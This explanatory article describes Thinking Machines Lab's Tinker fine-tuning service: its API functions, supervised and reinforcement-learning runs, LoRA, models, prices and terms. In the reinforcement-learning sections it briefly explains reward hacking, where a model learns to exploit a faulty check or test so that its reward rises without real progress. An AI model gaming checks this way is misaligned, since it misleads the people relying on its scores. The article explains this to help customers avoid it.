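# Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, and its 2026 update for programming

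## What Tinker is and how it came about

Tinker is a paid cloud service that lets customers train existing AI language models on their own data. Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company, sells the service and runs the computers. It launched Tinker on 1 October 2025. The first users were AI researchers, and businesses that want a model fitted to their own work have since joined them. On 5 November 2026 the lab added Inkling 2 Small, its own model, which was trained on a great deal of programming. This release is the "coding update" to Tinker, and there is no separate edition for programmers.

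### The basic ideas

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that determine what text it produces in response to a given text. Training adjusts those numbers. A developer first trains the model on an enormous, general body of text, which few companies can afford to do. After this stage, the model only continues the text it receives. Given "How do I descale a kettle?", it may well produce three more household questions, because web pages often contain lists like that. *Post-training*, which covers all the training that comes after, turns the model into an assistant that answers the question.

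*Fine-tuning* is the part of post-training that outsiders most often do themselves. They train a finished model further on chosen material so that it does a particular job better. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) gives the example of a company that builds a product recommendation engine and wants the model to understand shoppers' preferences better. A Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Mira Murati's Stealth AI Lab Launches Its First Product* mentions fine-tuning models to solve mathematical problems and draft legal agreements.

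There are two main ways to fine-tune a model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the customer supplies example answers and the model learns to reproduce them. An insurer might supply ten thousand letters from its best claims staff, each paired with the claim it answered. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce each letter when given its claim. *Reinforcement learning* needs a way of scoring attempts instead of example answers. To learn to write spreadsheet formulas, for example, the model tries each task many times, a program runs every formula and checks the result, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The weak point is the check, because if it also passes a formula that just contains the expected number, the model can learn to write formulas like that.

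Tinker works on *open-weight* models, which developers can download and customise, as Ghaffary (2026) explained for Bloomberg. They can also run these models wherever they choose. Customers of a closed model can use it but cannot access its weights. A company that publishes a model's weights may still keep its training data private.

Many of the largest open-weight models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text. This reduces computation, but all the weights still have to be stored. Nobody assigns the "experts" a speciality, and the division of labour between them emerges in training. Inkling, the first model that Thinking Machines Lab trained from scratch, has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for an average prompt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone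 can access* (2026). Model names often include both figures. For example, Qwen-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active ones.

### Why training a large model took a team

The inactive weights still have to be held in memory, which makes big models hard to train. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. That is several times the memory of any single GPU, the type of chip used for nearly all such training, and training needs more memory still to calculate how each weight should change. The work therefore has to be spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange results, and as SiliconANGLE noted, writing code that runs well in that setting takes highly specialised skills.

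In practice, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, teams had to rent or assemble clusters of GPUs, align the software drivers and write scripts to coordinate the machines. Jobs often failed halfway because of a hardware error or a synchronisation bug, and the team could lose data and face a long restart. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists much the same work: hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs, setting up software libraries and debugging failed runs. The lab has an obvious interest in making the old way sound bad, and an investor writing about a promising start-up may have one too, but their account is consistent with the arithmetic.

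With Tinker, the customer writes an ordinary Python script that sends instructions to the lab's computers through an API, a set of commands by which one program can control another. The lab schedules the work, allocates machines and handles failures. To keep costs down, it uses LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so that several customers' runs can share the same hardware.

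Tinker handles the hardware work of fine-tuning, but customers must still choose the data and devise a score that cannot be gamed. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* cautions that using the service takes significant machine-learning expertise. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledged in the launch announcement that good results depend on getting many details right, so it released the Tinker Cookbook, an open-source library of training methods that users can run and adapt.

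### Why train a model instead of prompting one

Instead of fine-tuning, a company could write instructions for a general model such as ChatGPT. Prompting needs no training data, and the company can change its instructions in a few minutes. Training is therefore justified only if it achieves something that instructions cannot.

One possible reason to fine-tune a model rather than just prompt it is reliability. *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's announcement of the model of that name, gives the example of writing without the letter "e", which the lab says prompting alone cannot reliably produce. The lab had Inkling fine-tune itself to do this. The model drafted a plan, generated a test and training data, ran the training through Tinker and loaded the new weights, after which its answers no longer contained the letter. Hardly anybody needs a model that does this, but a business with a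 strict house format, or a rule that must hold in every one of a million replies, has a similar problem.

Tinker's other main attraction is control. According to Contrary Research, its core customers are academic labs and applied research teams that want to train on proprietary data, keep ownership of the resulting model, and choose where to run it. A company that sends prompts to a closed model cannot choose where the model runs, and its supplier may change or withdraw the model.

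However, general models keep improving without effort from customers, and a new release can overtake a model that took months to tune. Demand also did not look strong before Tinker's launch. Contrary Research reports that only 13% of AI workloads ran on open-source models in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier. This small share could mean that most companies do not need a model of their own, or that they do but the tools were too poor. Thinking Machines Lab holds the second view and says it built Tinker on that basis. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* described the launch as a sign that the founders saw more flexibility and economic value in fine-tuned open-weight models than in closed ones such as GPT-5, at least for now.

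The lab now considers its view vindicated, because business customers have trained models that beat the leading general models at the customers' own tasks. These results show that such gains are possible, but they are weak evidence of how common the gains are. Customers chose which results to disclose, and a company whose fine-tuning didn't help has little reason to announce it.

### The lab and the history of the product

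Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. According to Contrary Research, her five co-founders had also worked at OpenAI. They were Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch, Luke Metz and John Schulman, who also co-founded OpenAI and helped design ChatGPT. Zoph, Tulloch and Metz had left the lab by the end of January 2026. By the time it was publicly announced, the lab had recruited roughly 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. People close to Murati said there was no clear product vision when she began raising money in the autumn of 2024. The February announcement was more definite, and its stated priorities included helping people adapt AI systems to their specific needs.

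Tinker, the lab's first product, followed about eight months later. Crouse (2025) reported in *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product* that it opened on 1 October 2025 as a free private beta, with usage-based prices to come within weeks. Customers had to join a waiting list. They could choose from 14 text-only models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Research groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley had already tried the service, as had Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

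On 12 December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input* (2025) announced that anyone could use the service without joining a waiting list. The lab also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model built for long chains of reasoning and for using other software as a tool. It has a trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Qwen-235B-A22B. Two more Qwen models accepted images, so customers could train on photographs, screenshots and diagrams. Users could also query a model during training, through commands compatible with software written for OpenAI's models.

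For its first nine months, Tinker offered only other companies' models for fine-tuning. On 15 July 2026 the lab added its own model, Inkling, which it had trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (a token is a word or part of a word, or the equivalent in other media). Thinking Machines Lab said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and recommended it as a base for customisation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also described the lab as concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Axios reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inkling also brought audio to Tinker. On 30 July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced a model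 of 276 billion parameters, which the lab says performs roughly as well as Inkling at about a quarter of the size.

By the anniversary review on 15 October 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had added more than 20 models to the original 14. The models ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters and included families from several other developers, including DeepSeek and GLM. The customers had also changed. The early researchers knew how to post-train a model but did not want to manage the machines, so the lab worked on scheduling and failure recovery. Business customers cared more about speed, security and inference (running the finished model to generate text).

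Three weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab made Inkling 2 Small available through Tinker. Its weights were closed at first, but the lab planned to publish them the following week, after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The lab has since added a still smaller model to Tinker, Inkling 2 Mini, which can run on a laptop and had open weights from the start (*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 20 November 2026).

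### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about Tinker comes from Thinking Machines Lab. This hardly matters for questions about what the lab sells and on what conditions, because its documentation, price list and terms of service are the best sources on those. But many of the experiments on its training methods, and the programming scores released with its new models, also come from the lab, and its commercial interest matters more there.

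Customers' reports are more independent than the lab's own statements, though sometimes only slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, for instance, is a detailed technical account by a forecasting company that has used Tinker since the launch, but it appears on the lab's own website. Press coverage adds less than its volume suggests. The Decoder and InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* both repeated the lab's statement that a user can switch models by changing a single string of code, but neither outlet described testing this by running a training job.

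Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports an independent test in which the lab's model scored 20 on a standard set of tasks, level with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. The lab had advertised a design that passes text through some of the model's layers three times and so reaches answers in fewer tokens. In the test, Inkling 2 Mini used about 38% more tokens than the Qwen model, but about 2.8 times less computation. This does not contradict the lab's claim, which came from comparing more passes with fewer in a research version of the model. However, a buyer who had read only the lab's page could easily have expected Inkling 2 Mini to use fewer tokens than a competitor. The test covered the model as released and did not measure how well or how reliably Tinker trains it further.

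Thinking Machines Lab is a private company and doesn't have to publish its accounts, so public figures for its revenue and valuation come mainly from press reports.

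## How a training run on Tinker works

A customer can control a Tinker training run from a laptop because Thinking Machines Lab's GPUs do the heavy computation. The GPUs hold the model, generate its text and calculate how its weights should change. The customer's computer holds the training data and runs the *loop*, the part of the customer's Python script that selects the next examples, requests an update and determines when to stop. The customer chooses the *loss*, a formula that turns the model's output into one number, which is lower when the output is better. For reinforcement learning, the customer also supplies the tests that score the model's attempts.

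Customers decide how to use their data and training loop, both of which Thinking Machines Lab's anniversary review described as staying under the customer's control. They still have to send the training text to the lab's servers, where the training runs, but they can score the model's outputs on their own machines. For example, a company training a model to write programs sends out the tasks, gets programs back, and can test them without sharing the tests with the lab.

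### The four functions

`sample` generates text. The customer's program sends a prompt, already split into tokens, along with the number of answers to generate and their maximum length. Tinker returns each answer's tokens and the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token when generating it. Reinforcement learning requires those probabilities later.

`forward_backward` takes a batch of training examples and the name of a loss. In the forward half, the GPUs run the examples through the model and compute the loss. In the backward half, they work back through the layers to find the *gradient*, which gives, for each number being trained, how much the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. The call does not change the model. Gradients from several calls add up, so a customer can split a large batch into pieces.

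`optim_step` moves each trained weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, the usual method, sets the size of each move using running averages of recent gradients, which limits the effect of any one unusual batch. Each call includes a learning rate, which scales all the moves, so the customer can change it during the run.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*, `save_state` stores a checkpoint with both the trained weights and Adam's running averages, so the customer can resume exactly where the run stopped. Generating text does not require the averages, and a separate function saves only the weights, which is faster and takes less space. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, the current reference page for these commands, also lists a function that exports the weights in a format other software can load.

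A reinforcement learning run calls these functions repeatedly in the order given here, though it need not save a full checkpoint every time. It must still pass the new weights to the machines that generate text, or `sample` would keep using the old ones. A supervised run needs `sample` only to check the model's progress.

### A supervised run: learning from old bug fixes

Suppose a software company has several thousand old bug reports, each paired with the change that fixed the bug. One report is about a monthly summary that leaves out the last day, and the fix replaces `day < last` with `day <= last`.

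The company's program joins the report and the fix into one sequence of tokens. At every position the model has to predict the next token, and the program attaches a weight to each prediction, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* explains: 0 for tokens in the report and 1 for tokens in the fix. The model therefore reads the report but learns only to write the fix. The loss is

L = −Σₜ wₜ log p(xₜ)

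where xₜ is the token at position t, wₜ is its weight, and p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gives to that token after seeing all the correct tokens before it. The sum runs over every position in the sequence.

If the model gives three tokens of the fix probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, they add 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22 to the loss. The middle token, perhaps the `<=`, accounts for most of the total and contributes the most to the gradient. After `optim_step`, the model gives that token a somewhat higher probability in this context and, if training goes well, in similar ones. The loop then continues with the next batch of reports.

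A bug usually has more than one good fix, though. The company's programmer could have written `day < last + 1`, which does the same thing for whole-numbered days, but this loss would penalise the model for giving that fix a higher probability than the one the programmer wrote. The model learns to imitate the company's programmers, including their habits and mistakes.

### A reinforcement learning run: learning from tests

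Tests avoid this problem because they check what a program does. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up a shop's sales for a month. The customer's loop uses `sample` to generate four programs and runs each one in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage. Two pass the tests and two fail, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

The loop then subtracts the average reward, 0.5, from each reward, which gives *advantages* of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. This calculation is a simple form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that compares several answers to the same task. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04* uses the same calculation for school mathematics problems.

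The four programs go back to the lab's GPUs with their advantages, and `forward_backward` computes the policy-gradient loss:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ [pθ(xᵢₜ) / q(xᵢₜ)] × Aᵢ

Here θ is all the numbers being trained, i is the program (1 to 4), t is the position in it, and xᵢₜ is the token at that position. pθ(xᵢₜ) is the probability that the model being trained currently assigns to that token, given the task and the program so far, and q(xᵢₜ) is the probability the token had when `sample` produced it. Aᵢ is the advantage of the whole program. The minus sign is needed because `optim_step` lowers the loss, and the aim is to raise the probability of programs with positive advantages.

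At the first update, p and q are nearly equal, so the fraction is close to 1 and the advantage determines each push. Suppose all four programs open with the same line. Each token in that line gets two pushes of +0.5 and two of −0.5, which cancel out, so the model learns nothing from it. Later, the two programs that pass have `day <= last`, while the two that fail have `day < last`. All four pushes then make `<=` more likely at this point and `<` less likely.

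Training then raises the probability of every token in a passing program, including those in an unhelpful comment or a badly chosen variable name. The reward doesn't indicate which line made the program pass. Such accidents tend to average out only over many tasks, because unhelpful comments appear in failing programs too.

The fraction p/q corrects for differences between the model that wrote the programs and the model being trained on them. Their probabilities can differ even when their weights are identical, because the software for generating text and the software for training round numbers slightly differently. The gap is larger if the customer saves time by training on programs from a slightly older version of the model. If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the program was written and has 0.25 now, the current model would produce it more often than the sample suggests, so the loss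 counts it 1.25 times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Importance Sampling* states the formula for whole answers, but the accompanying code applies it to each token and sums the results, as above. The two versions give the same gradient when p equals q, and their gradients differ more as p and q move further apart. The lab has advised customers to monitor the gap, since training on answers from a model that differs too much can ruin the run.

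The model learns only when programs in the same group get different rewards. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero. If just one passes, it gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. In the lab's tutorial, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters tries 16 problems per step, eight times each. In the printed results, the model learned nothing from 50% to 75% of the problems at each step because all eight answers got the same reward. The average reward went from 0.070 to 0.078 over ten steps, with dips in between, which is too little to count as learning. A customer therefore needs tasks that the model can sometimes solve and a longer run than the tutorial's ten steps.

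The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, according to the formula in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*. In the example, this would turn ±0.5 into ±1. It would also give relatively more influence to tasks that nearly all attempts fail or nearly all pass. Tinker's tutorial omits this step, but customers can add it with one line of code because their own program computes the advantages.

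*Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker*, in Thinking Machines Lab's cookbook, describes a full-size run of this kind, which trains a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competitive programming problems. At each step, the model makes eight attempts at each of 128 problems, and the customer's sandbox has to run all 1,024 programs. The lab reports that after 190 steps, and nearly 195,000 programs, the model solved 52.4% of a set of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at the first attempt, up from 23.6%. Before training, it had solved only 34.3% even with eight attempts at each problem. The gain is large, but some of it could come from the model learning to finish within the 24,576-token limit rather than programming better.

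### LoRA: training a small addition to the model

In both runs, `optim_step` changes only the weights that LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds to the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the method at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its input at each layer. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

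W' = W + (α/r)BA

where W stays fixed and training changes only A and B, two much thinner matrices. The *rank* r sets how thin they are, and α is a constant that scales the addition.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. Tinker's default rank is 32, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, so the LoRA matrix B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Each has 131,072 numbers, for a total of 262,144 to train, or about 1.6% of the number in the original matrix. Doubling the rank would double the total to train.

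The product BA is the same size as W but much more constrained. A reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 32 values, and B maps those values to 4,096 outputs. Training can therefore choose which features of the input to respond to, but no more than 32 per matrix. Whether this is enough depends mainly on how much the model has to learn from the data. The lab's own experiments suggest that it is enough for reinforcement learning and for small supervised datasets.

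B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses α = 32 in its experiments, so the factor α/r is 1 at rank 32 and 1/8 at rank 256. Dividing by r lets a customer change the rank without searching for a new learning rate.

LoRA also reduces the computation needed for training. For each token, full fine-tuning of an N-by-N matrix W takes about 3N² multiplications: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and N² to compute the gradient for W. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr multiplications for the thin matrices. At N = 4,096 and r = 32, it needs 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. LoRA reduces memory by a larger proportion, because Adam needs running averages only for the numbers being trained. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training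 GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

### Why many customers can share one model

If two customers fully fine-tune the same model, they end up with two different sets of weights, and each set needs its own machines. With LoRA, W is the same for everyone, and only the customers' A and B matrices, known as *adapters*, differ.

Hu and colleagues calculated that one hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters takes up 354 gigabytes. Their adapters were unusually small, with a rank of 4 and only some of the matrices trained, and Tinker's are bigger. Judging by the parameter counts that Thinking Machines Lab gives for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an adapter of rank 32 on all its layers would have roughly 90 million parameters, which is still only about 1% of the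 model.

Tinker can also train several adapters at the same time on one copy of the model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood*, Tinker assigns each run to a pool of machines, which repeatedly carries out a training step for all its customers together. The lab calls each repetition a clock cycle. The bug-fix company's examples and another customer's legal letters can go through the same cycle. The GPUs multiply both by the same W, then add the bug-fix adapter's output to the result for the bug-fix examples and the legal adapter's output to the result for the letters, without either adapter affecting the other.

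Sharing lowers the cost because a lone LoRA run uses its hardware inefficiently. The fixed model fills most of the memory, however small the adapter is. *PLoRA* (2025) also reports that a single run fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Nvidia A100 occupied only about 17% of the GPU's capacity for parallel work. Other customers' examples can use part of the remaining capacity, and all the customers split the cost of keeping the model in memory.

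Reinforcement learning leaves even more idle time. The GPUs have no work from the customer while the sandbox tests the programs, and the machines reserved for training sit idle while the model writes. Yu, Singh and colleagues at Huawei (2026) found in *MARLaaS* that writing answers and waiting for tools typically takes 10 to 100 times as long as updating the weights. They built a system that lets several reinforcement learning runs share one base model and proceed at their own pace. It cut training time from 24.5 hours to 3.7 for a 14-billion-parameter model on a task using a search tool.

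That is the 85% reduction in their headline, but it is measured against the slowest alternative. A system without sharing took 12.7 hours when the same chips handled both writing and training. Sharing alone did not help, since the shared system took 16.2 hours when all the runs had to wait for one another. Most of the gain therefore came from the scheduling. Tinker's pools also work in step, but the lab says a customer whose tests are still running misses a cycle without delaying anyone else. The lab has not published figures for how busy its GPUs are, so outsiders cannot tell how much it saves.

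Sharing slows customers' runs somewhat. A small batch takes as long as a large one because both have to wait for the cycle to finish, although the lab charges only for the computation used. A badly written loop loses more time if it waits for the result of `forward_backward` before requesting `optim_step`. Each training step then takes three cycles, instead of the one it would take if the program sent both requests at once. An earlier version of the documentation put a cycle at about ten seconds. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take a little over eight hours with the wait and under three without it.

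### More control than uploading a file

Large cloud companies also sell LoRA training. *ALTO* (2026) lists Azure OpenAI, Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file of example answers, picks a few settings and later receives a trained model.

For the bug-fix run, uploading a file of examples might work just as well, because the examples exist before training starts, the loss is standard, and the company has no particular reason to intervene partway through. In the run with tests, the current version of the model has to write each batch of programs, so a file prepared in advance can't contain them. An upload service would need some way to run the customer's tests and feed the scores back into training, and the customer could change only what the provider had made adjustable.

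On Tinker, all of this is in the customer's own code. The loop can drop tasks that have become too easy, switch from supervised training to reinforcement learning, or test the model every 20 steps and stop when it no longer improves. Customers can also write their own loss function. For example, a company with pairs of fixes, one accepted by its reviewers and one rejected, could train the model to prefer the accepted kind. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a custom loss is slower because it takes an extra forward pass.

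Tinker gives users more control than an upload service does, so they can make more mistakes. An upload service would normally choose a sensible learning rate, but Tinker leaves that choice to the user. LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and according to Thinking Machines Lab, people who keep their old setting often conclude that LoRA works poorly. The lab's advice has changed, and its earlier documentation recommended a rate 20 to 100 times higher on one page and 10 times higher on another.

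Thinking Machines Lab's *Cookbook Recipes* lists short training loops that show every step, and complete recipes for mathematics, programming, forecasting, search tools and other uses. One recipe covers longer programming jobs, where the model works in a computer terminal over many steps. Thinking Machines Lab says each task comes with its own software environment and a script that tests the result. A beginner can start with a recipe and change only the data, which is not much harder than uploading a file.

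### What the customer still has to get right

Tinker will train a model on bad examples as efficiently as on good ones. The lab's earlier documentation includes a demonstration that teaches a model Pig Latin from seven phrases, which are inconsistent. One turns "split" into "plit-say", moving one consonant to the end, while another turns "space" into "ace-spay", moving two. After six updates, the model made eight attempts at "coffee break", including "offey-coy eak-bray", and none was quite right. No amount of training on those examples could have taught the model one consistent rule. Seven phrases would probably have been too few anyway, and the lab warns that this is not a good way to train.

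Programming data needs similar care. The team behind DeepCoder, which the cookbook's programming recipe imitates, removed duplicate problems and any with fewer than five tests, according to *Open, Compact Code Generator*. *Code-R1*, another open project that trains models to program, kept 10,000 of the 26,000 problems in one collection. It warns of wrong tests, tasks that are unsolvable because they refer to a missing image, and sandboxes that don't match the environment the tests were written for.

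A wrong test does more damage than a wasted example. Suppose that in the run with four programs, a faulty test passes one of the two bad programs. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75. The bad program is now reinforced as strongly as the good ones, whose advantages have halved. If the same fault affects hundreds of tasks, the model will learn to exploit it, and the average reward will rise as it does.

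For this reason, the reward cannot also serve as the evaluation. The customer needs separate tasks that the model never sees in training, with tests that somebody has checked by hand, and should run the model on them before and after training to measure what the training achieved. In its guide to research with the cookbook, the lab tells users to set up the evaluation before they train anything. The tools do not ensure that the evaluation is fair. In one example in the earlier documentation, a language model grades the answers, and unless the customer names a different grader, the model being tested grades its own answers.

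## Models, prices and terms, and what customers could use instead

### The models on offer

Tinker's price list, *Models & Pricing*, has 23 models, plus three that Thinking Machines Lab marked for retirement on 23 October 2026. It does not yet include Inkling 2 Mini. Eight of the 23 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, four are Nvidia's Nemotron models, and three are Thinking Machines Lab's own. Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and OpenAI (the open-weight GPT-OSS models) have two each. The models range from 4 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three times as many as the biggest model on the service in mid-October.

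Thirteen of the models accept images as well as text. They include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, which gained this ability recently, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new*. Only Inkling and Inkling-Small accept audio. Inkling 2 Small is newer and cheaper but doesn't, so a company would have to transcribe its recorded phone calls before training that model on them. Two of the Qwen models are *base* models, which have had no post-training and suit researchers who want to do all of it themselves.

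The lab also retires models, after which customers can no longer train or run them on Tinker. On 12 June 2026 it retired 19, including all six of Meta's Llama models, and a month later it retired Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2 Thinking, added in December 2025, was available for exactly six months. An adapter works with only one base model, so when that model is retired, the adapter's owner has to run the old model somewhere else or train a new adapter on the replacement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* says the lab aims to warn customers in advance, but it sets no fixed notice period and advises customers not to depend on any one model.

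### Prices and the cost of a run

Tinker charges separately for the text a model reads (input), writes (output) and trains on. The table gives the prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of training with three passes over 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, a total of 60 million tokens.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Input | Output | Training | 60-million-token run |
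|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | 0.195 | 0.60 | 0.44 | $26 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 | $90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | 0.70 | 5.60 | 4.10 | $246 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion (17 billion) | 1.65 | 7.50 | 6.60 | $396 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 | $1,920 |

The lab says it prices mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters. This helps explain why Inkling 2 Small costs less to train than Qwen3.8-27B, even though Inkling 2 Small has more than 20 times as many total parameters. But Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has the same number of active parameters as Inkling 2 Small and costs 4.4 times as much. Inkling 2 Small may be cheaper to run, or the lab may be accepting a lower margin to draw customers to its own model.

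The standard price for Inkling 2 Small covers examples of up to about 64,000 tokens, and the version that takes up to 256,000 costs twice as much to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes only in a long-context version, at the price in the table.

A whole project costs more than a single run, because customers test the model before and after training and often need several attempts to find good settings. Trying four learning rates on Inkling 2 Small would raise the cost from $90 to $360. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) mentions a tutorial that trained Qwen3-8B four times over on 7,244 examples for about $25, including failed runs. Neither the tutorial nor the price list shows how many runs a typical customer discards.

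Reinforcement learning is more expensive, since the customer pays both for the model to write each attempt and for training on it. The cookbook's DeepCoder run produced nearly 195,000 programs. If they averaged 8,000 tokens each, though the true figure could be well above or below that, the run would cost about $1,560 for writing and $1,150 for training at current prices for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model on the service.

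Prices rose and then partly fell during 2026. According to Huynh, the lab raised input and output prices by about 50% and training prices by about 10% on 17 July, and attributed the increases to the rising cost of computing. Some models' prices rose much more, with GPT-OSS-120B going up by 91% for output and 42% for training. In its October review, Thinking Machines Lab mentioned price cuts without giving figures, but older price lists show some of them. At the end of August, modelcompare.dev's *thinkingmachines* (2026) listed the long version of Inkling at $3.74 for input and $9.36 for output, and both prices have since halved. The output price for Qwen3.5-9B has fallen from about $2.00 to $0.81.

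The cuts do not seem to apply to training. The nine models priced in both Huynh's July list and the current one still cost as much to train as they did after the July rise. Customers whose models generate a lot of text have therefore gained more than those who train on fixed examples. The lab is also offering the four current Nemotron models at half price for a limited time. It can change any price with immediate effect.

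Storing checkpoints is free up to 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints, whichever comes first, and costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month on the paid plan. If a customer on the free plan reaches a limit during a run, Tinker saves one last checkpoint and stops the run. Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker checkpoint* shows an example of a full checkpoint that takes up 306 megabytes. At that size, a loop that saves often would reach 100 checkpoints long before it filled 100 gigabytes.

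### Ownership and downloads

Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the lab claims no ownership of the data customers upload or the text their models generate. If a customer fine-tunes Inkling, the lab still owns Inkling but makes no claim to the customer's changes (with LoRA, the adapter). Other companies' models stay under their makers' licences, which customers have to check themselves.

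Customers can download any checkpoint they have saved, according to Thinking Machines Lab's product page. To use one elsewhere, they can load the small adapter alongside the original model or merge the two into a single model that runs without the lab's software, as the lab explains in *Manage Checkpoints*.

The contract allows less than the documentation does. Its download clause covers open models that existed on 10 January 2026, the date of the terms, and excludes the lab's own models unless the lab agrees in writing. Read literally, this leaves out Inkling and most of the current range. Axios reported that the lab has put Inkling's full weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, so the lab probably does not want to enforce that reading. Still, a company planning to build a product on a downloaded model could reasonably ask for written permission.

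### Data protection

The lab promises not to train on customers' content or share it with others who would use it to develop their technology. However, the data processing agreement attached to the terms lets the lab anonymise personal information in that content and process the result "for its own purposes". It is unclear how much this allows, or how it fits with the broader promise.

Companies also want to control which of their staff can see the data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions* describes projects that each have their own members and roles. One role lets a person or program use a finished model without seeing how the company trained it. By default, new work goes into a shared project that everyone in the organisation can read and change, so a team with confidential data has to choose another project or alter the setting. For larger customers, the lab has added single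 sign-on, logs of who did what, and private network connections.

In July Huynh noted that the lab had no public SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of a company's security controls. The lab's October account of its new controls did not include one.

The standard terms prohibit uploading legally protected information, including health and financial information, so they are poorly suited to some of the companies most concerned about privacy. A hospital would have to remove it first or negotiate an enterprise agreement, which takes precedence over the standard terms.

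### Forbidden uses and how the lab enforces the rules

The terms ban illegal, fraudulent and harmful uses. They also bar customers from using Tinker to develop products that compete with the lab's, which could be a problem for another AI company, and from benchmarking the service.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets further rules for the lab's own models, including modified and downloaded copies. It prohibits using them to help create weapons capable of mass casualties, write malicious code, produce sexual material involving minors or track people without authorisation. It also prohibits automated decisions that affect a person's rights in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. An insurer could train Inkling to draft decisions on claims, but a person would have to make the final decisions.

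The lab may inspect customers' use and content to enforce its terms, automatically or by hand, but it does not commit to doing so. Its subcontractors include OpenAI, which provides a moderation tool, so some customer content may pass through a competitor's systems. The lab can suspend a customer immediately, and the customer still owes any charges that build up during the suspension. A customer who objects can go to arbitration in San Francisco, but the terms include no quicker appeal. They also include no information on how often the lab carries out inspections or suspends customers. Once a customer has downloaded a model, the lab can no longer monitor its use and must rely on others to report violations.

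### Reliability and waiting times

The ban on benchmarking makes it harder for outsiders to find out how well Tinker runs. Thinking Machines Lab reported in October that customers could send tens of thousands of requests at once without getting stuck in a queue, that updates never paused training runs, and that it had twice moved the service to newer GPUs with no downtime. It didn't give an overall uptime figure or waiting times for busy hours.

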